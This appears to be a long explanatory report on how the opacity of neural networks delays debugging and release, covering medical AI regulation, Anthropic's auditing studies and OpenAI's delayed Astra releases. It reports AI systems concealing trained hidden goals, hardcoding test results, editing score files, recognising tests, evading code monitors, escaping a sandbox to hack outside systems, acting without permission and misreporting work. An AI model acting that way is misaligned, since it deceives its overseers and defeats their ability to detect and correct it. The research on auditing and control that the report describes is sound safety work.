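standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.15
upper limit ≈ 0.88 × e^(1.96 × 0.15) ≈ 1.18
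```

With a tenth as many women, there would have been about 8 and 9 interval cancers in the two groups, and the upper limit would have been about 2.25. The researchers could not then have ruled out that AI doubled the number of missed cancers. This calculation doesn't use the program's source code. Even if the code had been readable, the researchers would still have had to wait for tumours to grow and observe how radiologists reacted to the scores. A trial of hand-written software with the same endpoint would have needed about as many women and as many years.

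Opacity matters more when the software changes. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the company has since released newer versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The figures for interval cancers were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

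This is encouraging, and researchers can make such a comparison without waiting years for new cancers to develop. But the comparison can't show how radiologists would work with the new scores. Engineers also can't use a list of changes to show that the trial still applies to a retrained version, just as they can't use one to show that Tesla's old test miles still apply. But even if the program were written in readable code, an update that changed how it scores tumours would need new tests.

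Transpara had FDA approval and a European CE mark without MASAI's main result, so the manufacturer could sell it before that result was available. The wait may still have slowed adoption at hospitals that wanted evidence about missed cancers before they gave up the second reader.

### Generative models

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA has given some such devices Breakthrough Device designation, which offers developers closer contact with reviewers but does not allow them to sell the device. Cognita Chest X-Ray received it in March 2026 and Aidoc's First Read in June, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Both draft a chest X-ray report for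 a radiologist to check.

Reviewers couldn't interpret the weights of neural networks even before generative models, although the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that with generative models "we're moving past a place where you can really see completely under the hood". AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* reports that Aidoc's chest x-ray AI, First Read, has the same underlying architecture as a product for abdominal CT scans that the FDA has already cleared.

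The more important difference is that these products write reports instead of answering yes or no. A yes-or-no detector can be wrong in two ways, and testers can count both kinds of error. A written report can omit a fracture, invent one, put it on the wrong side or describe it so vaguely that the doctor ignores it. The FDA acknowledges that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Opacity therefore matters more for these products than for detectors, because reviewers can't make up for it with a complete test.

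On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate neural networks in medical imaging. The approach draws on how physicians are trained and assessed (FDA, 2026). A device would first undergo benchmark tests, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which would make its approach more like that of American car regulators.

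Many developers would build their devices on another company's language model, whose details they may not know. The FDA has suggested that model companies could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. This would reduce the problem of commercial secrecy, but the weights would still be uninterpretable.

The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. Patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent in hundreds of responses by the time the comment period ended on 19 October, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Meanwhile, some generative products reach patients without premarket authorisation through the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which exempts participating companies from it while they collect data on real use. One of these companies, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

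## Auditing a language model trained to hide a goal

The FDA can approve a detector for collapsed lungs without understanding its weights because testers can measure how well it does its one narrow task. A general-purpose language model isn't limited to one task, and it may behave better in a test than in use. Researchers have therefore tried to find faults by looking inside the network. If that worked reliably, engineers could find a fault before it appeared in a conversation, and opacity would delay them much less.

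In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test of this idea. They trained a language model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked four teams of researchers to identify the goal.

### A goal made of 52 flaws

The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters and score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Both versions went through three stages:

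1. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour needless decimal places, for example, and answers that end by recommending a film.
2. They trained the model to exploit most of these flaws in its own answers. Marks and colleagues used example answers and reinforcement learning, while the replication used pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
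3. They trained the model to keep the goal to itself. In the replication, another language model invented questions likely to draw out a confession, and training then favoured the answers that gave nothing away.

In both versions the researchers left five flaws out of the second stage. The replicated model exploited those five too, although it had only read about them. It had apparently learned a general strategy of writing whatever a reward model would score highly, rather than a list of habits. After the third stage, it almost never mentioned this strategy when questioned.

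Someone chatting with such a model might notice chocolate in an unlikely recipe and an odd film recommendation in an answer about photosynthesis, but it is hard to guess what connects them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the connection. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

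Marks and colleagues also got the model to reveal its hidden goal without examining its weights. When they had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the flaws. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. At that rate, twenty samples would have a 91% chance of including at least one such revelation (1 − 0.886²⁰). But in the replication, both methods failed almost completely after the third stage. Models with the same goal and similar training can evidently differ greatly in how easy they are to audit.

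### How a sparse autoencoder works

Few of the thousands of numbers in a language model's hidden state mean anything on their own. Amodei explains that a network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, so most units respond to many unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to undo it by rewriting the hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list.

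In the standard version, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save its hidden state *x* at one layer. The autoencoder then computes a strength for every feature and uses the strengths to rebuild the state:

```
f = max(0, A x + a)
x̂ = B f + b
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)
```

- *f* is the list of feature strengths. It is longer than *x*, but most of its entries should be zero.
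- *x̂* is the rebuilt state. Each column of the matrix *B* is the direction that belongs to one feature.
- Training adjusts *A*, *a*, *B* and *b* to make the loss small. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In an invented example, a hidden state consists of two numbers and the autoencoder has three features. The first has the direction (1, 0) and responds to needless decimals. The second has the direction (0, 1) and responds to film recommendations. The third has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and responds to anything that pleases a reward model. The state (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, and also 2 times the third alone. Both descriptions are exact, but with λ at 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.28 for the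 description with two features and 0.20 for the description with one, so training favours the one-feature description.

The loss doesn't measure what a feature means, so after training, a person or another language model has to name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. The name may be wrong or too narrow. The list of features is also incomplete. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

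In the replication, the researchers added up each feature's strength at the token that marks the assistant's turn and examined the top 20. One of these, feature 30277, was active when the model wrote needless decimals, put a country's population in brackets, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described the flaws. The feature therefore connected habits that look unrelated from outside the network, and an auditor would need that connection.

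In the original Llama model, before the extra training, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor who relied on a label based on the original model might have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the model's hidden goal when they examined the feature, and they write that they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

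### Clues from features and clues from training data

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and uses tools to carry them out. The agents could chat with the target model, look at its features and search its training data by meaning. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to solving the puzzle.

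Features and training-data searches supply different kinds of evidence. A feature suggests something to ask about. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent used features to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. A search of the training data can return whole sentences, and this model's documents described its flaws in plain language, so an agent that found the right document was close to the answer. Searching documents doesn't involve reading the network. OpenAI found goblins in its fine-tuning data in a similar way.

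The human experiment doesn't separate these contributions cleanly, because Marks and colleagues had trained their autoencoder on the synthetic documents too. The replication used an autoencoder that wasn't trained on them, and feature 30277 still appeared. This is modest evidence that the features carry information of their own.

Searching the training data would probably work less well for faults that nobody planted. No document told GPT-4o to flatter people, so OpenAI's engineers could have searched the data for a long time without finding a sentence that explained the flattery. Outside auditors often don't have access to the training data.

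### Success rates of automated auditors

A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would have about the same chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴ = 43%), so either the agents kept making the same mistakes or the correct finding was hard to pick out. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this puzzle, which may have inflated the result.

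*AuditBench* is a broader test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using documents that describe it or example conversations that show it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results across all 56 models.

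| Tools available to the agent | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the target model, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings for the target model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the hidden state meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

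The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. The five tools that used the internals, including sparse autoencoders, helped mostly with models that had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing. For those models, the tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

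These percentages are generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. In a real audit, someone would have to find out which guess was right. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might use the tools better.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. On one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could write the start of the model's answers.

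Another case, in which a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, may be more informative about readability. One of the model's active features represented the input and output formats of programming contests. This was closely related to the fault, yet the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A feature can indicate the subject of a computation without showing what the model will do with it, whereas a person who finds `if temperature > 20` in the greenhouse program can read the behaviour directly.

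People still improve the results of automated audits considerably. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, without training them to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these and two harmless models. A researcher who didn't know which was which then identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated reports alone were enough to identify only one saboteur. For the other two, the auditor had flagged incriminating conversations individually but left them out of its overall summary, and in the average scores they were obscured by many minor oddities.

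The two hours don't include running the conversations, and these saboteurs didn't try to escape detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested ten models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability. It concludes that such exercises reveal weaknesses in auditing methods but don't provide "quantitative guarantees or a reliable safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

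### Simpler methods and partial circuits

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because the autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The test included kinds of request that differed from the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with weights fitted to examples labelled harmful or harmless, and it takes very little compute to fit.

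*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a similar experience. Autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without them did about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which the advantage disappeared once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

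These comparisons are slightly unfair to autoencoders as auditing tools. A probe can only detect something that researchers have already named and collected examples of, while an autoencoder produces a list of features without a predefined target, which is what an auditor needs when the fault is unknown. However, *AuditBench* tested that situation, and autoencoders still helped little.

Circuit tracing, a more ambitious method, tries to follow how features activate one another, which would come closer to readable logic than a list of active features. Amodei gives the example of a model answering a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". An engineer could use such a chain to find the step where a wrong answer arose. But when Amodei wrote the essay, researchers had traced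 only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

All of these audits also concern faults that somebody had planted, so researchers could score the results against a known answer. A company about to release a model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *AuditBench* warns that planted faults may be easier to find than those that develop over the whole of training, because narrow extra training changes a small part of a model's internals in a way that people can interpret fairly easily. Planted faults may also be harder to find, because researchers trained many of these models to deny their behaviour. ChatGPT, by contrast, flattered people openly, and users noticed within days.

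### Repair by AI researchers

Once developers know what the fault is, agents can help remove it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, including sycophancy, deception and invented claims. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result.

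The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the training covered:

```
share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)
```

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 on a test has closed a quarter of the gap to a score of 1. The researchers combined these shares from several tests for the same fault with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

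For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Most of them retrained the model on selected examples of its own output, so the agents repaired faults without explaining them. Work on jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training) was a partial exception, because the agents combined retraining with edits to an internal direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusal.

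"Mitigate" is accurate because the faults remained. In two later runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. OpenAI probably would not have called the April 2025 fault fixed after an improvement that small.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't run it and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which inflates its score. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero, but the score is a geometric mean, so failing to improve on a single test is enough to bring it to zero. The comparison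 therefore mainly shows the value of many attempts, which a company can afford because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a person $150.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. The improved model scored 65% on automated test conversations about the same ten faults, and the version Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet 5 came surprisingly close on this measure, but it did not replace the work of Anthropic's engineers, who also had to deal with many matters outside those ten faults.

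How much time this saves depends on the length of each experiment. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take 75 hours of machine time. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on its own for days, and each attempt needed three days of training and testing, the same 150 runs would take 450 days. A company could run some of them at once, but that would cost more. Chen and colleagues expect longer experiments to slow repair as faults become harder to observe. They also point out that the agents have nothing to improve against when a fault has no benchmark. OpenAI had no benchmark for sycophancy in April 2025.

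### Amodei's race and the state of interpretability in 2026

Amodei considers it nearly unacceptable to deploy very capable AI without understanding how it works. He argues that many of AI's risks come from opacity, because developers who can't see a model's mechanisms can't predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. He compares questioning the model to asking people whether they are terrorists. His estimates suggest that very capable AI will probably arrive before interpretability becomes a reliable diagnostic tool, like an MRI scan. He thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years.

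To close the gap, he proposed that companies and universities put more effort into interpretability and that the United States restrict chip exports to China. If this gave democratic countries a lead of a year or two, they could spend part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Interpretability would then set the pace of development because governments and companies had chosen to wait for it. Without a lead, he expected competition to rule out any slowdown.

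Amodei also describes a delay that opacity already causes in mortgage lending. The law requires lenders to explain some decisions, so they cannot use a model that nobody can explain. Making the model's logic readable would directly remove that obstacle, which it would not have done for a breast screening trial.

Anthropic's own target was more ambitious than Amodei's bet. It wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The most promising step since then is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026. The lens turns a hidden state into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text:

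```
J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))
```

*h* is the hidden state at one layer, and *h_final* is the state at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in *h* would alter *h_final*. *J* is this derivative averaged over a thousand texts, so it reflects what a state generally leads to rather than its effect in a single text. *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for words, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

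In a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". These words almost describe the hidden goal and are much easier to read than feature 30277. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how the company used the lens to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When asked to improve a system's performance, the model instead edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. The edit was visible in the transcript, so the lens helped to interpret the fault more than to detect it.

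Another experiment gave information that ordinary testing couldn't. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the scenario was a test, though removing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways.

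The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model can do most routine work, such as writing fluently, without them. A stylistic fault, such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, might therefore never appear in the lens.

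By late 2026, the target still looked distant. The best tools in *AuditBench* did not look inside the network, and they missed four in ten planted behaviours even with ten guesses. The study appeared five months before the Jacobian lens and didn't test it. It did test the logit lens, the cruder method from which the Jacobian lens developed, and found little benefit. Better results on planted goals are plausible in 2027, but "most model problems" would also have to include natural faults, and nobody has a list of those to score against.

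### Auditors that nobody can read

If AI speeds up programming and research, it may speed up debugging just as much, and the bottleneck would then disappear by itself. The repair experiments support this where a good test exists. But an AI auditor is itself an opaque network, so a developer who relies on one has two systems to check.

The objection matters less when the auditor reports a fault. If an agent claims that a model recommends too much bottled water, a person can test the claim by asking the model for hiking advice. They can check a verifier's counterexample in the same way. But there is no such check when the auditor reports that it found nothing, and this is the report companies need before a release.

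A clean report is worth only as much as the auditor's record of finding faults. Suppose, with an invented starting figure, that one model in ten has a hidden goal, and that an audit finds 42% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is still 6%:

```
(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06
```

To bring it down to 1%, the audit would have to find about 91% of hidden goals.

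The auditor may also be wrong in ways nobody planned. A manager who read only the automated summaries in the sabotage experiment might have approved two of the three saboteurs. In the repair experiments, 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) broke the rules. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but some tried to hide a forbidden method from the program that approved their code. The researchers caught them partly because the agents described what they were doing in their written reasoning, and noted that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

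Developers can limit the problem by keeping the test away from the agent, as Chen and colleagues did when they hid one benchmark and had a separate program do the scoring. This works for faults with a clear test. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers could be dangerous in research that people find hard to judge, because their mistakes would pass unnoticed. The best available safeguard is to plant faults and count how many the auditor misses. A company would need to do this again whenever it changed the auditor or the kind of model being audited, and each time it would have to train a new set of faulty models.

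## OpenAI's delayed Astra releases in 2026

Developers in the United States don't need a regulator's approval to release a new language model, so OpenAI and its rivals decide for themselves when they have checked a model enough. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI decided several times that it needed to do more checks. It delayed parts of the work on GPT-6 Astra, a model that can write software and operate a computer with little human help, and then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

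### Delays between July and November

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exam used an unknown software bug to escape their test environment and look for the answers. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

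| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI finds that Astra may have critical cybersecurity capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations |
| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet during training, and a second pause begins |
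| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's October release |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The second pause was broader than the first, covering training, evaluation and any tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, including internal use. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives its length as 11 days, so it must have begun on the day of the incident.

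The customers' wait is harder to measure. Four weeks passed between the finding of 7 August and the first release of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and its replacement came on 17 November, so customers got an update between 17 and 47 days late. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI had promised to widen access to that model in the days after its limited release. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the replacement went to ChatGPT Work, Codex and outside developers on the same day.

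### What each delay waited for

| Delay | Main cause | Link to opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | Insecure test environments | Weak |
| Largest training run, held until 28 August | Insecure environments and too little evidence of safe behaviour | Partial |
| GPT-6 Astra's release | Dangerous capability | Weak |
| 11-day pause in September | Insecure test environments | Weak |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's cancelled release | A behavioural fault that OpenAI had found but not removed | Fairly strong |

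The large run is the hardest to classify because OpenAI gave two reasons for holding it. In August, OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment means a model acts as its developers and users intend. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said the wait was due to the time it took to set higher safety and security standards for the training environment. Opacity could have prolonged the search for evidence but little of the engineering work, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the time was divided between the two.

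### Faults in readable software

The two training pauses had little to do with opacity, because the immediate faults were in ordinary software and its settings. In September, a configuration error let the research model, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, contact a public chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

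OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that had some limited connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program whose source code is public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the source code had contained a fix for the mistake since February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version had come out.

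Because the code was readable, OpenAI and outside software maintainers could patch the flaws individually once the agents had found them, and training resumed within 11 days. Engineers can't fix flaws one by one in this way when they retrain a model. OpenAI also cut off live internet access during training, a restriction similar to Waymo's ban on roads that might flood.

Opacity has an indirect role here. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running untrusted software, because it cannot yet rely fully on a model's alignment. If engineers could verify from the weights that a model would never try to escape, flaws in its sandbox would matter less. But a system that can attack others must be isolated even if people understand how it works. Security researchers isolate hand-written malware, for example, although they can read every line of it.

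### A dangerous capability

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model has "Critical" cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met this definition, making it the first model the company had rated Critical.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but it might have seen some of them during training. OpenAI couldn't read the model's weights to check for stored answers, so it built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test.

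Any program with the same capability would have needed most of the remaining work. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added checks on users' conversations, and limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could misuse the model without understanding its weights, and it would not become less dangerous just because OpenAI's engineers understood them.

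### GPT-6.1 Astra's trade-off

GPT-6.1 Astra had a fault that OpenAI could measure but had not removed. During tests, it sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

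GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier versions, which could give up when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that avoided unauthorised actions. This trade-off resembles the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks may also reward it for continuing without asking permission.

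In hand-written software, the code that sets the number of attempts could be separate from the code that asks for permission, so a programmer could raise the number from 3 to 10 without changing how the program asks for permission. OpenAI instead planned to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

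OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the cancellation. The September pause was still in force for the first three of those days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also found regressions in their resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. The released model therefore still had a problem with honest reporting, one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

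This delay is the best evidence in the Astra releases that debugging can determine when a model is released. OpenAI had a finished model and a planned release month, and it waited because of the model's behaviour. The evidence is incomplete because the reasons come from OpenAI and the replacement contained other improvements that also took time. A separate program could have blocked some unauthorised actions without retraining, as such checks already do in OpenAI's products, but a program that recognised every misleading report would have been much harder to build.

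### Good results that prove too little

A developer can also be unable to tell whether a model is safe even when its tests find no fault. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model very hard or impossible security tasks, on which it could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of cases, and that Astra never did. The launch announcement two days later gave figures of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra in what seems to be the same test.

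Other results were less reassuring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra still received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The two organisations tested different situations, so both results may be right. A customer can't work out from either result how Astra will behave in a third situation.

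On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The bound for test miles shows part of the reason. If a model passes 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. The result is much weaker if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises 90 of the 100 and behaves well in those because it expects to be watched. Only 10 tests then say anything about its ordinary behaviour:

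```
100 informative tests:  1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03
 10 informative tests:  1 − 0.05^(1/10)  ≈ 0.26
```

The failure rate in ordinary use could now be as high as 26%. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. If engineers could read a model's logic, they could check directly for a rule that depends on whether the model is being tested. Opacity therefore matters more here than in any other part of the Astra releases. How much delay opacity caused is less certain, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite these doubts.

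### Monitoring written reasoning

Models like Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check this reasoning for signs that a model intends to cheat or break a rule. The chain of thought is the closest thing the company has to readable logic, but like the explanations from Tesla's driving network, it may omit what determined the action. OpenAI calls a model more monitorable if monitors can more reliably detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

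In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less likely to write down incriminating information and had more control over what its reasoning contained. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor. So Astra probably misbehaved less often, but OpenAI was less able to confirm this. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that monitorability had declined again in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

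OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*). He also described the reliability of reasoning monitors as "progressively diminishing" (quoted on the commentary site The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’*, 2026).

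Pachocki was describing his view of the whole industry, not reporting that poor monitoring had delayed a particular model. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* describes his proposal as making further scaling depend on sufficient evidence of safety, with shared thresholds, outside audits, and voluntary pauses when developers can't show that they have the risks under control. If monitors supply much of that evidence, the proposal would delay a less monitorable model for longer, even if its behaviour had improved.

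OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring system added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. The system includes classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token, and programs that investigate alerts. The classifiers can flag a suspicious pattern without explaining how the model works. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The September run continued for much longer than that after its alert, so the response was the slow part at that point.

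### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement-learning run that trains one of the most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety-critical industries have used safety cases to support deployment. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, during training.

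The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of safeguard that the documentation should cover:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean their training tasks, avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and measure how often it recognises tests, with limits that can block further work. Automated graders shouldn't see its written reasoning.
- **Containment.** Developers should use intermediate versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes and networks, then close any gaps they find.
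- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect unauthorised actions, alert someone on duty and pause the run before it causes harm. Developers should store records in a form that no one can alter afterwards.

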